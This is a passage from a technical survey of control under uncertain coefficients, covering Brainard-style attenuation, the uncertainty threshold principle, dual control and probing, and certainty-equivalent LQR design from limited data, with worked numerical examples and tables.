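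The input that minimizes the current period's loss is now (s/r) x. With s = r, that means letting wages keep up with prices. The input with the most predictable effect is still zero, which here means the strictest possible wage control, so uncertainty about b makes the policy tougher. With r = s = 1, the best policy in the last period sets u at 78% of inflation if b is known, and at 74% if the standard deviation of b is as large as its mean. The input is smaller, as attenuation requires, but Shupp counts this as a more vigorous policy, which is right in the ordinary sense of the word. In his two-period version, uncertainty about b strengthens the controls whenever s = r lies between about 0.3 and 2, but weakens them for some smaller values of s.

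A positive cross term in the cost can also reverse the effect of an uncertain a. The term rewards inputs that oppose the state, and once s exceeds a r/b, the certainty-equivalent input pushes the expected state past zero. Uncertainty about a is always a reason to bring the next state closer to zero, which requires a smaller input when the controller is overshooting.

### Uncertain inflation persistence

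*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) analyzes the case Bernanke mentions, in which a central bank does not know how persistent inflation is. An aggressive response can then be best, because bringing inflation down early reduces uncertainty about its later path. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters dampens the response.

In that model, a higher interest rate lowers output one period later, and lower output reduces inflation one period after that. The bank minimizes the squared deviation of inflation from its target, plus a weight times the squared output gap, the difference between output and its normal level. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010) notes that Söderström's result depends on this weight being positive. If the bank cares only about inflation, certainty equivalence holds again. The output weight plays the same role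 as r. Without it, the bank already aims to bring expected inflation all the way to target as soon as its instrument allows, so uncertain persistence doesn't change its policy.

Pinkwart also found that the answer depends on the level from which inflation is measured. Söderström measures inflation as a deviation from its long-run average and assumes that persistence is independent of the shocks to that deviation. But if persistence multiplies the whole inflation rate, a central bank with a 2% target faces uncertainty even when inflation is exactly on target, and slightly lower inflation would reduce it. Even then, the bank should keep its interest rate a little higher than certainty equivalence prescribes. Pinkwart applied this to a 2010 proposal by Olivier Blanchard and colleagues to raise inflation targets from 2% to 4%. Under uncertain persistence, the change would raise the neutral interest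 rate, the one that suits an economy on target, by more than the usual calculation suggests. He does not think either assumption is right in general, because the answer depends on the true covariance between persistence and the shocks.

The argument returned after inflation rose in 2021 and 2022. *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (2023) gives three reasons for central banks to act forcefully, the first being uncertainty about the persistence of inflation, followed by threats to their credibility and the harm from acting too late. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) concluded from an estimated model of the euro area that high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave calls for raising interest rates earlier. They describe their policy as robust and as insurance against inflation that lasts longer than expected,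 so its boldness may come partly from planning for bad cases rather than from the variance of persistence itself.

In a real economy, both kinds of coefficient are uncertain, and theory alone can't settle whether uncertainty should make policy more or less active. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a study of the Australian economy in which the answer depended on which part of the model was uncertain. It also reports that when Brian Sack allowed for parameter uncertainty in a model of the United States, the recommended interest rates moved much closer to the smooth path the Federal Reserve had actually followed. Two other economists found the same for Britain. Uncertainty about the effect of interest rates may well dominate in those models, though the researchers were trying to explain smooth interest rates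 and used only the shocks that had actually occurred.

### Coefficients that move together

The direction rule assumes that a and b vary independently. If they don't, their covariance enters the gain:

k = P [a b + Cov(a, b)] / [r + P Var(b) + b² P]

A positive covariance means that the input tends to have the most effect when the lean is about to grow fastest, which favors a larger gain. In Shupp's fiscal model, the covariance is negative if the uncertain quantity is η, the speed at which output responds to demand. A fast-responding economy reacts more to government spending but also closes more of the gap without it, so spending has the most effect when it is least needed.

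Correlation between the coefficients affects the cost more than the gain. When both coefficients in the running example have a variance of 0.25, a correlation of +0.8 gives a best gain of 0.741 and a cost of 1.99. A correlation of −0.8 lowers the best gain only to 0.653 but raises the cost to 7.82. If a and b always stayed in exact proportion, a single gain would cancel the lean whatever their values, much as one interest rate can offset a demand shock whatever the slope of the Phillips curve.

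### The uncertainty threshold

Multiplicative uncertainty can also make control impossible. Return to independent coefficients and ignore the cost of effort. A controller at state x that sets u = −k x faces an expected squared next state of

[(a − b k)² + Var(a) + Var(b) k²] x² + σ²

The bracket is smallest at k = a b / [b² + Var(b)], where it equals

m = Var(a) + a² Var(b) / [b² + Var(b)]

No input can do better, since this is the minimum over all values of u at the current state. If m is below 1, the expected squared state settles at a finite level under the best gain, which is called mean-square stability. If m is 1 or more, the wind makes the expected squared state grow without limit under every controller, linear or not. The Riccati equation also converges only if m is below 1, because each iteration multiplies P by roughly m when P is large.

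*The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) presented this as a fundamental limit on optimal decisions under dynamic uncertainty. *Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle* (Ku and Athans, 1977) extended it to a problem with several variables.

The second term of m has a simple reading in terms of Brainard's problem. There, the best policy leaves a fraction v/(1 + v) of the loss, where v is Var(b)/b². Here, the system multiplies whatever remains by a² before the next decision. If a is known, the controller can keep up only if

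v < 1 / (a² − 1)

For the running example, this allows Var(b) up to about 4.8, which makes the standard deviation more than twice the mean. If a is 2, so that the lean doubles at every step, the limit on Var(b) is 1/3. The table compares these limits with those of a controller that keeps the certainty-equivalent gain, for b = 1, q = r = 1 and known a.

| a | Certainty-equivalent gain | Largest Var(b) with that gain | Largest Var(b) with any controller |
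|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 1.70 | 4.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.087 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.618 | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 2.703 | 0.1248 | 0.1250 |

Attenuation nearly triples the tolerable variance when the lean grows by 10% a step, but raises it by only about 2% when the lean doubles each step. A slowly growing system can be controlled with a smaller gain, but a fast one needs nearly all of the certainty-equivalent gain to stay bounded, however unreliable the input is.

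Suppose commands travel over an unreliable radio link, so each one either arrives and has a fixed effect or gets lost and has none. Then m is a² times the probability of loss. A system that doubles at every step can tolerate losing just under a quarter of its commands, and one that grows by 10% can tolerate losing about 83%. The gain that minimizes the expected squared state is the one that brings the state to zero when the command arrives. It is cautious only compared with the gain calculated from the average effect of all commands, including the lost ones.

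Uncertainty in a alone can exceed the threshold. Tesfatsion proved that no limiting optimal control law exists once Var(a) reaches 1, even if the controller knows b exactly. She simulated ten periods with a mean of 2 for a, no wind and an initial state of 1, and averaged 50 runs. With a standard deviation of 1 for a, the average total cost was 44. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it was 8,202, and the average cost rose from about 6 in the first period to about 2,270 in the last. The true expected total cost in the second case was 13,162. The simulated average fell short because a few extremely high-cost runs account for much of the expectation, and the 50 runs included too few of them. Tesfatsion took the result as support for earlier researchers, who had warned that the expected squared error can hide large swings that are unlikely but not negligible, and had recommended looking at the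 whole distribution of costs.

### Optimal but unstable

Many control problems discount the future by multiplying the cost at step t by α^t, where the discount factor α is slightly below 1. Ku and colleagues showed that an optimal rule then exists as long as m is below 1/α, a weaker requirement than m below 1. When m is between 1 and 1/α, the optimal rule leaves the system unstable.

Suppose a is known to be 2, with b = 1, Var(b) = 0.35, q = r = 1 and α = 0.95. Then m is about 1.04 and 1/α is about 1.05. The gain that minimizes the expected discounted cost is 1.476, but under it the expected squared state still grows by 3.7% a step, or about 38-fold in 100 steps. The total discounted cost is finite because the weight on cost falls by 5% a step, so the discounted costs shrink by about 1.5% a step.

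Under the certainty-equivalent gain, 1.599, the expected squared state grows by 5.6% a step. This is slightly faster than the discount shrinks the weights, so the discounted cost is infinite. Attenuating the gain makes the cost finite here, but the expected squared state still grows.

Ku and colleagues recommend checking stability separately whenever a problem combines discounting with uncertain coefficients. Their claim that optimality and stability do not conflict when the coefficients are known is too strong. For example, if a = 1.1, b = 1 and r = 1 are known exactly, the penalty on the state is light (q = 0.01) and the discount is heavy (α = 0.8), the optimal gain is 0.08 and the lean grows by 2% a step. A designer who notices this can choose a larger gain, but no gain will help when m is above 1.

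Guo and colleagues also use a discounted cost, but they avoid the problem by considering only gains that achieve mean-square stability and assuming that at least one exists.

### Other standards of stability

The threshold depends on judging the system by its expected squared state. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, generalized it to other standards by borrowing from information theory. They consider a system with a known growth factor a and a control coefficient that changes randomly at every step, and they measure in bits how fast a controller can shrink the state. Growth by a factor of a adds log₂ a bits of uncertainty per step, so the controller needs a capacity above that number. If the designer wants the average of |x| to the power η to stay bounded, the capacity is

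C(η) = max over d of −(1/η) log₂ E[|1 + B d|^η]

where B is the random control coefficient and d is the input as a multiple of the state. With η = 2, this equals ½ log₂(1 + 1/v), and the condition is the same as the uncertainty threshold for known a. At v = 0.25, for example, the capacity is 1.16 bits. A system that doubles at every step needs 1 bit, and the running example needs 0.14.

*When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) contains a corresponding condition for a faulty sensor, whose reading is the true state times a random number with mean 1 and variance v. A controller can stabilize a system with such a sensor if ½ log₂(1 + 1/v) exceeds log₂ a.

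Smaller values of η give weaker standards, which a controller may meet even when the expected squared state explodes. Suppose the lean doubles at every step, half of all commands get lost, and b is 2 for the rest. Then m is 2, and the expected squared lean at least doubles at every step under any controller. But a controller that sets u = −x removes the whole lean each time a command arrives, leaving only the latest gust. The lean reaches about a thousand times the size of a gust only after ten losses in a row, and the chance of being in such a run at any given moment is about one in a thousand. Whether this system counts as under control depends on how much harm these rare, large leans do.

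At the other extreme, as η grows without limit, the standard becomes a guarantee that the state never leaves some fixed range, as in traditional robust control. For the pole with a = 1.1 and b equal to 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, minimizing the expected cost gives a gain of 0.51, well below the certainty-equivalent 0.703. With either gain, the lean grows whenever b is 0.1. To guarantee that the lean shrinks at every step, ignoring the wind, the gain must be between 1 and about 1.105, roughly 50% more than the certainty-equivalent gain. A gain in that range would also work if b were permanently 0.1.

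## Steering with a fixed but unknown control coefficient

A learned model usually makes the same error at every step. If it overestimates a motor's strength by 20% today, it will do so again tomorrow. In this case the control coefficient b is fixed but unknown, and Var(b) measures the designer's uncertainty about its value. The error persists unless the controller can learn from the effects of its own inputs.

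### Too much gain and too little

In the running example with a = 1.1, let b be normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With a fixed gain k, each step multiplies the lean by 1.1 − b k. The pole stays up only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so b k must be between 0.1 and 2.1.

| Gain | Pole falls if b is below | or above | Probability of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 10.5 | 15.9% |
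| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 5.5% |
| 0.703 | 0.14 | 2.99 | 4.3% |
| 0.88 | 0.11 | 2.39 | 4.1% |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 24.3% |

When effort is not penalized, the certainty-equivalent gain is 1.1, which removes the whole expected lean in one step and gives a 6.9% probability of falling. Brainard's formula with v = 0.25 reduces the gain to 0.88 and the probability to 4.1%. With a gain of 0.5, the probability rises to 5.5% because the push is too weak when b is small. The safest gain is about 0.83, with a probability of 4.0%.

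So attenuation makes the loop safer only if the gain starts out too high. With an effort penalty of r = 1, the certainty-equivalent gain is 0.703, which is already below the safest value. If b were redrawn at every step with the same variance, the best gain would be 0.633. With a fixed b, lowering the gain from 0.703 to 0.633 raises the probability of falling from 4.3% to 4.6%.

Falls from too much gain can also be faster than falls from too little. With a gain of 0.5 and b = 0.1, the lean grows by 5% a step. With a gain of 1.1 and b = 2.1, the lean switches sides and grows by 21% each step, which leaves a fallback controller less time to take over.

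More than half of the remaining risk comes from the 2.3% chance that b is negative. In that case a push has the opposite of its intended effect, and no positive gain can keep the pole up.

The long-run expected cost can't be used to rank these gains, because each leaves some chance of a fall and so the expected squared lean grows without limit. If b were redrawn at every step, all six gains would keep the expected squared lean bounded, since a variance of 0.25 is far below the uncertainty threshold. With a fixed b, the designer has to choose a finite horizon, rule out extreme values of b, or minimize the probability of failure, and the best gain may depend on that choice.

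### The margin that comes with optimality

Some optimal controllers tolerate a large error in b without being designed to. Engineers measure this tolerance by the gain margin, the range of factors by which the input's true effect can differ from its assumed effect without making the loop unstable.

The classical result is for controllers that measure the whole state and act continuously. In the one-state case, the state changes at the rate a x + b u, and the optimal gain satisfies

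b k = a + √(a² + b² q/r)

If a is positive, b k is more than 2a. Holding the state in place takes only b k = a, so the optimal controller pushes back more than twice as hard as it must. The loop therefore stays stable if the true coefficient is at least half the assumed one, with no upper limit. Safonov and Athans (1977) showed in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* that regulators with several inputs are also robust to large changes in the system. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list this margin among the reasons linear-quadratic design is popular.

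Attenuation uses up part of the margin. If a designer cuts the optimal gain by 20%, the guarantee covers a true coefficient down to only 62.5% of the assumed value, instead of 50%.

A controller that acts in discrete steps has a narrower margin, because it can't correct an excessive input until the next step. In the running example, the certainty-equivalent gain of 0.703 stabilizes the system for any b between 0.14 and 2.99. If a is 3, the corresponding gain of 2.703 stabilizes it only for b between 0.74 and 1.48.

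The guarantee also depends on measuring the whole state. Many controllers have to estimate part of it from noisy readings, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from the model. Under additive noise, it is still optimal to treat the estimate as the true state, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that controllers that do this have no guaranteed margins.

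Doyle's counterexample has two states, one input and one noisy measurement. With the weights and the disturbance set to 1, the optimal loop becomes unstable if the input is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than in the model. The filter uses the wrong coefficient to predict the state, so the error distorts both the state estimate and the effect of the control input.

Weaker control barely helps here, because an input 6.25% stronger than assumed destabilizes the loop however heavily the designer penalizes effort. A lighter penalty on effort and a larger assumed disturbance reduce the margin further. With the state weight and the disturbance intensity both set to 1,000, an input 0.1% stronger than assumed destabilizes the loop. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

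### Controlling and learning at once

A controller with a fixed gain does not use the evidence about b that accumulates while it runs. The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" in 1960 for a controller that both steers the system and learns about it. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with ordinary adaptive control, which learns from past observations but does not plan for future ones. A dual controller accounts for the effect of its present input on what it learns later.

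Suppose the controller knows a and observes the state exactly, and its current belief about b is a normal distribution with mean b̄ and variance V. The wind is also normal, with variance σ². After an input u, the variance becomes

V(new) = V σ² / (σ² + V u²)

and the mean becomes

b̄(new) = b̄ + [V u / (σ² + V u²)] × [x(t+1) − a x − b̄ u]

The last bracket is the surprise, the difference between the state that occurred and the state predicted from the belief. A larger input always leaves less variance, whatever the surprise, and an input of zero does not change the belief.

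The simplest way to allow for the remaining doubt is to apply Brainard's formula afresh at every step. To minimize the expected value of the next squared state plus r u², the controller sets

u = −a b̄ x / (r + b̄² + V)

Control theorists call this the cautious law. Certainty equivalence leaves out V. As the controller learns, V shrinks and the two laws converge.

### When caution stops the learning

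The cautious law is optimal at the last step, when nothing learned can be used later. Before that, it can perform very poorly. Suppose that x = a = 1, effort carries no penalty, and the wind has variance 1. The belief about b has mean 0.1 and variance 1, so even the sign of b is very uncertain.

Certainty equivalence prescribes u = −10. On average this removes the whole lean, but uncertainty about b adds V u² = 100 to the expected squared state, for a total of 101 with the wind included. This incautious push also reduces the variance of the belief about b by 99%, from 1 to 0.0099.

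The cautious law gives u = −0.099. The expected next squared state is 1.99, barely below the 2 expected with no input, and the variance falls by only 1%. Because such a small input produces little information, the uncertainty is almost as high at the next step and again keeps the input close to zero. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

The cautious input grows with the state unless b̄ is zero or the variance is infinite. Klenske and Hennig's statement that such a system will never learn or act, even if the state is far from its target, is exactly true only in those two cases. With x = 100 in the example, the input is −9.9, which removes 99% of the variance. If the system is unstable, turn-off therefore tends to end by itself, but only after the state has grown large enough to force a strong response, which may be too late for a pole or an aircraft.

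Turn-off is worse if b changes slowly over time, because uncertainty about b then grows again whenever the controller's inputs are small. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, recommends the cautious controller for constant or almost constant parameters but calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

### Looking two steps ahead

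A controller with two steps left can benefit from probing. The table continues the example, and its last column gives the sum of the expected squared states after each step, assuming the second input follows the cautious law, which is optimal for the final step.

| First input | Expected squared state after one step | Variance removed | Expected total over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% | 4.98 |
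| −0.099 (cautious) | 1.99 | 1% | 4.96 |
| −0.5 | 2.15 | 20% | 4.80 |
| −10 (certainty equivalence) | 101 | 99% | 103 |

The best first input is about −0.5, five times the cautious input and a twentieth of the certainty-equivalent one. It makes the first step slightly worse than the cautious input does, but improves the second step by more. If a controller used certainty equivalence for both steps, its expected total would be infinite rather than the value in the last row, because in the second step it would divide by a new estimate of b that could be arbitrarily close to zero.

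Probing saves only 3% here because the controller can use the information only once. Over ten steps, the expected squared states add up to 65 if the controller does nothing and to 10 if it knows b exactly, so the controller has much more to gain by learning early. Even then, a first push of −10 would be a mistake, because the expected squared state after the first step alone would be 101.

The figure of −0.5 comes from numerical integration, as no formula for it exists. The second input depends on the updated mean and variance of b, and the first input appears in the denominators of both. With the best second input, the expected squared state at the end is

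a² x(1)² V(1) / [V(1) + b̄(1)²] + σ²

where x(1), V(1) and b̄(1) are the state, variance and mean after the first step. Before that step, x(1) and b̄(1) both depend on the random surprise. The controller therefore has to average a ratio of polynomials in a normal variable, which has no closed form. Each additional step nests another such average inside the last, and the polynomials increase in degree.

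A few dual control problems have exact solutions. In *A simple dual control problem with an analytical solution* (1976), Sternby constructed one in which the system has four possible states and the input changes the probabilities of moving between them. Most other solutions are numerical. Karl Åström and Anders Helmersson computed the optimal law for an integrator, a system with a = 1, in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). When the state is far from its target, the optimal input for such a system is close to the cautious one, which is then already large enough to be informative. When the estimate is poor and the state is only moderately far from its target, the optimal input can be larger than either simple law gives.

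Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, used a small neural network to approximate the dual control law for an integrator whose control coefficient changes over time. The resulting controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

### How much probing is worth

In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse measured the value of probing. A known push moves the state away from zero at each of two steps, and the controller counters it through a fixed but unknown coefficient b. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated each candidate first input 10,000 times and searched for the one with the lowest average cost. The table gives four of their seven problems.

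| Problem | Certainty-equivalent first input | Cautious | Best | Certainty-equivalent cost | Cautious | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive input (r = 1) | 2.53 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.23 |
| Cheap input (r = 0.2) | 5.30 | 2.69 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.50 |
| Mean of b is zero | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| No cost on the first state | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.605 |

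In the first two problems, the best input is well below the certainty-equivalent one, and the cautious law's cost is very close to the lowest. The three problems left out of the table are similar, with the best input at 54% to 59% of the certainty-equivalent one and the cautious law's cost within half a percent of the lowest. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious law's success to the short horizon and to accidental learning. The controller had to counter the known push anyway, so even a cautious input revealed something about b.

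Accidental learning fails when the mean of b is zero. The mean then gives no indication of which way to push, so both simple laws apply no control and produce no information about b. The best controller makes a sizeable push in an arbitrary direction and uses the observed response in the second step, which reduces the cost by 27%.

In the last problem, the state after the first step carries no cost, so experimenting adds little to the total cost. The best first input is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one and reduces the cost by 8%. The controller should therefore apply a larger first input than its point estimate suggests, even though b is the only unknown coefficient.

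In these comparisons, every controller has the correct probabilities for b and the correct noise variance. Bar-Shalom and Tse also tested three more elaborate approximations to the dual law and found that none consistently outperformed the cautious law or even certainty equivalence.

### An unknown sign

Sometimes the approximate size of an input's effect is known but its sign is not. In some paper-coating machines, for example, the sign can reverse as a blade wears, and operators switch off automatic control when the reversal makes the loop unstable.

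No fixed gain can stabilize an unstable system for both signs of b, so the controller has to find out the sign by acting. In the running example, b = 1 requires a gain between 0.1 and 2.1, and b = −1 requires one between −2.1 and −0.1. Rantzer (2026) notes in *Minimax optimal dual control* that no linear controller whose rule stays the same over time can handle both signs either.

Rantzer's controller plans for the worst case over both the disturbances and a bounded set of control coefficients, instead of averaging over a belief. It assumes the rest of the model is known, partly because the control coefficients are the only part a controller cannot estimate without using its input. When the data don't determine which coefficients are right, it adds randomness to the input to produce more informative data. Once it has enough data, it becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller.

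One simulated system has two states and one unstable direction, along which the state grows by 10% a step. The state starts close to the stable direction, where learning is not yet worth the disturbance it would cause. The controller therefore does nothing for the first three steps. It then randomizes its input for a single step and quickly learns the coefficients.

This design's guarantee is loose. In the simulated case, it bounds the expected cost at 100 times the sum of the squared disturbances, where the cost weights squared states by 0.1 and squared inputs by 0.01. But the guarantee holds for either sign of the coefficients, which no fixed linear controller can achieve.

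### When there is nothing to gain from probing

Feldbaum's two tasks interfere only if the input affects how much the controller learns. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse turned this observation into a theorem. They said a controller has a dual effect if its past inputs influence the covariance of its estimation error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For a linear-quadratic problem, they concluded that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect.

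A controller that knows a and b but measures the state with a noisy sensor illustrates why the condition makes sense. It can subtract the effect of its own input from each reading, so its uncertainty about the state doesn't depend on which input it chooses. Probing therefore yields no extra information, and the controller can treat its estimate as the truth. When b is unknown, V(new) depends on u, so this argument fails.

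The "only if" half of the theorem is wrong. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, reports that Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found a subtle flaw in the proof and gave a counterexample where certainty equivalence is optimal even though the inputs influence the estimation error. The "if" half still holds, so the absence of a dual effect is enough to justify certainty equivalence.

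An input can affect what a controller learns without affecting anything that matters to its objective. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, determine when this happens in a model with one unknown coefficient and no changing state. They consider only costs for which certainty equivalence is optimal in a single step, so only the value of information can justify departing from it.

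Let J(b̄, V) be the expected future cost for a given belief. An informative input lowers V by some amount and makes the new mean b̄ vary by the same amount, since the controller doesn't yet know what it will learn. The two changes cancel out, and the input has no effect on the expected future cost, if

∂J/∂V = ½ ∂²J/∂b̄²

This is the heat equation from physics. Within the class of functions that Wang and colleagues study, J satisfies it if and only if learning the true coefficient immediately would leave the expected future cost unchanged. In the turn-off example, knowing b would let the controller remove the lean at every step, so the condition fails and probing has value.

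A dual effect can also arise when the coefficients are known. In Corva's example, the sensor's noise variance is 1 + x², so readings become less accurate as the state moves away from zero. The controller's prediction of the next state has a variance of 2. If the controller keeps the predicted state at zero, the reading reduces this variance to 0.67. If it uses an input of 2, the reading is noisier and the variance falls only to 1.43. The smaller input therefore gives more information about the state, whereas a larger input always gives more information about b.

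### Probing at the right time

Klenske and Hennig revived an approximation that Tse and Bar-Shalom developed in the 1970s. For each candidate value of the present input, the method plans a path as if the estimates were true, then estimates how much the remaining uncertainty will add to the loss along that path. A numerical search selects the input with the lowest estimated total loss, so the choice accounts for later losses that an input would prevent by reducing uncertainty. Klenske and Hennig extended the method to nonlinear models, including small neural networks.

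They compared it with certainty equivalence and with a common shortcut that adds an uncertainty-reduction bonus to the certainty-equivalent objective. An oracle given the true parameters provided a lower bound on cost. The table shows average costs over 50 runs.

| Experiment | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | With exploration bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, unknown b, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
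| Cart with a free period for exploring | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with one irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart with parameters assumed to drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the second experiment, a cart on a rail with unknown slopes must first stay still, then has a few steps in which its position doesn't matter, and finally must follow a demanding path. The certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident and still had a poor model when the hard part began. The bonus controller explored from the start, when movement was penalized. The dual controller did not explore until position stopped mattering, then explored aggressively, which eliminated about 70% of the avoidable cost of certainty equivalence.

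The dual controller was also selective about what it explored. In the third experiment, it ignored a slope that was not on the cart's route, while the bonus controller sometimes explored it. In the fourth, the model assumed that the slopes drift, so uncertainty about them kept growing. The bonus controller made repeated detours to measure them again, and its cost was about 50 times that of certainty equivalence. The dual controller let its uncertainty grow about the part it had already passed.

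Dual control had a lower average cost than certainty equivalence in all four experiments, but only the second experiment showed a difference clearly larger than variation between runs would explain. In the last two experiments, dual control eliminated only about 15% of the avoidable cost. It also takes far more computation, because the numerical search repeats the whole planning calculation for every input it tries.

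The comparison leaves out the cautious law, so it doesn't measure how much turn-off would have raised the average cost. The bonus controller had the highest average cost in every experiment, which shows that adding exploration indiscriminately can be worse than ignoring uncertainty.

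## A linear controller learned from limited data

Engineers rarely start with a probability distribution for the control coefficient b. They start with data from a few experiments, and every coefficient they fit to those data is a little wrong. With several states and inputs, a and b become matrices:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

A system with n states and p inputs has n(n + p) unknown coefficients, or 18 for three states and three inputs. The task is to run N experiments, estimate A and B, and choose a gain matrix K. The controller u = −K x then runs for a long time without further learning.

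In a typical experiment, random inputs push the system away from rest for a few steps. Least squares then finds the matrices that best predict each state from the state and input before it. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proved a bound on the errors that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so quadrupling N halves the bound. Doubling the size of the test inputs also halves the bound for B. The bound for A depends on how much the inputs and noise move the state in the direction where they move it least, because the data contain the least information about that direction.

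The designer also needs to know how wrong the estimates might be. Theory can supply a confidence set, a range of systems that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. The bootstrap instead simulates new data sets from the fitted model, reusing the prediction errors from the fit, and measures how much the estimates vary between data sets. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap error estimates were about twice the true errors.

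### Four design methods

Let C(K; A, B) be the long-run average cost of gain K on the system with matrices A and B. Certainty equivalence minimizes this cost for the estimated system:

minimize C(K; Â, B̂)

Robust control minimizes the highest cost over the confidence set G:

minimize the maximum of C(K; A, B) over all (A, B) in G

Dean and colleagues start from this problem but solve a more tractable approximation. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead minimize the largest gap, across the possible systems, between the controller's cost and the lowest cost achievable on that system. They use this objective because it simplifies their proofs.

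Multiplicative-noise design treats the estimation errors as if they took new random values at every step:

minimize the expected cost when A = Â + noise and B = B̂ + noise, redrawn at each step

In *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, Gravell and Summers (2020) use the bootstrap to set the size of the multiplicative noise, then solve the Riccati equation for systems with random coefficients.

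Domain randomisation minimizes the average cost over a distribution D of plausible systems, each of which keeps its coefficients for good:

minimize the average of C(K; A, B) over (A, B) drawn from D

If D matches what the designer believes about the system, this gives the fixed gain with the lowest expected cost. No formula for that gain is known, so designers sample systems and search for it numerically.

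In the running example (a = 1.1, q = r = 1), suppose the estimate of b is 1 and the true value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The four methods give four different gains. Costs are in units of σ², the variance of the wind.

| Design method | Gain | Cost if b = 0.5 | Cost if b = 1.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.703 | 3.40 | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Multiplicative noise | 0.633 | 3.63 | 1.43 | 2.53 |
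| Domain randomisation | 0.761 | 3.27 | 1.58 | 2.43 |
| Robust control | 0.964 | 3.12 | 2.19 | 2.66 |

Only multiplicative-noise design lowers the gain below the certainty-equivalent value, and the lower gain raises the average cost by 3%. Under this design's assumptions, a weak push will probably be followed by a stronger one. But if b is really 0.5, every push is weak and the lean persists, so a higher gain is better on average. Robust control raises the gain further because it is designed only for the higher-cost case. With Fujinami and colleagues' version of the worst case, the gain is 0.755, almost the same as with domain randomisation.

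Attenuation can also be right for a fixed b. If effort carries no penalty, domain randomisation lowers the gain from 1.1 to 0.98, while multiplicative-noise design goes too far and lowers it to 0.88. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) makes a related criticism of multiplicative-noise design, that it provides robustness mainly in an average sense and does not explicitly account for the structure of the uncertainty. (LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, the standard name for this control problem.)

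### Why ignoring uncertainty becomes nearly free

Domain randomisation lowers the average cost in the table by less than 1%, even though b could be wrong by half its estimated value. With more data, this advantage shrinks much faster than the estimation error.

The reason lies in how cost depends on the gain. For one state, the excess cost of using gain k instead of the optimal gain k* is

σ² (r + b² P) (k − k*)² / [1 − (a − b k)²]

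*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) uses the matrix version of this formula. The excess is proportional to the square of the error in the gain, at least while that error is small.

Let V be the variance of the estimate of b. A certainty-equivalent designer applies the gain that would be optimal if the estimate were exact, so the error in the gain is roughly proportional to the error in b. The expected loss from not knowing the system is roughly proportional to the expected square of the gain error, and therefore to V. Since V falls as 1/N, so does this loss.

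Allowing for uncertainty changes the gain by an amount proportional to V, so it reduces the loss by an amount proportional to V², as in Brainard's problem. This reduction therefore falls as 1/N². As the data accumulate, a designer who ignores uncertainty still incurs a loss from not knowing the system, but a better design rule could remove almost none of it.

The next table shows both effects in the running example, with b equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below the estimate of 1. The loss is the excess cost of the certainty-equivalent gain over the best gain for each b, averaged over the two values of b, in units of σ².

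| Standard deviation of b | Relative amount of data | Best fixed gain | Loss from not knowing b | Saving from adjusting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.761 | 0.182 | 0.0194 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.715 | 0.030 | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 0.706 | 0.007 | 0.00003 |

Between the last two rows, the amount of data quadruples, the loss falls by a factor of 4.3, and the saving falls by a factor of 19. In the last row, adjusting the gain recovers 0.4% of the loss.

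The argument works only if the certainty-equivalent gain stabilizes every plausible system. If it leaves some of them unstable, the cost on those systems is unbounded, however small the squared errors are. Data count as plentiful only once this condition is met, and the number of experiments that takes varies enormously between systems.

### A robust guarantee and a faster one

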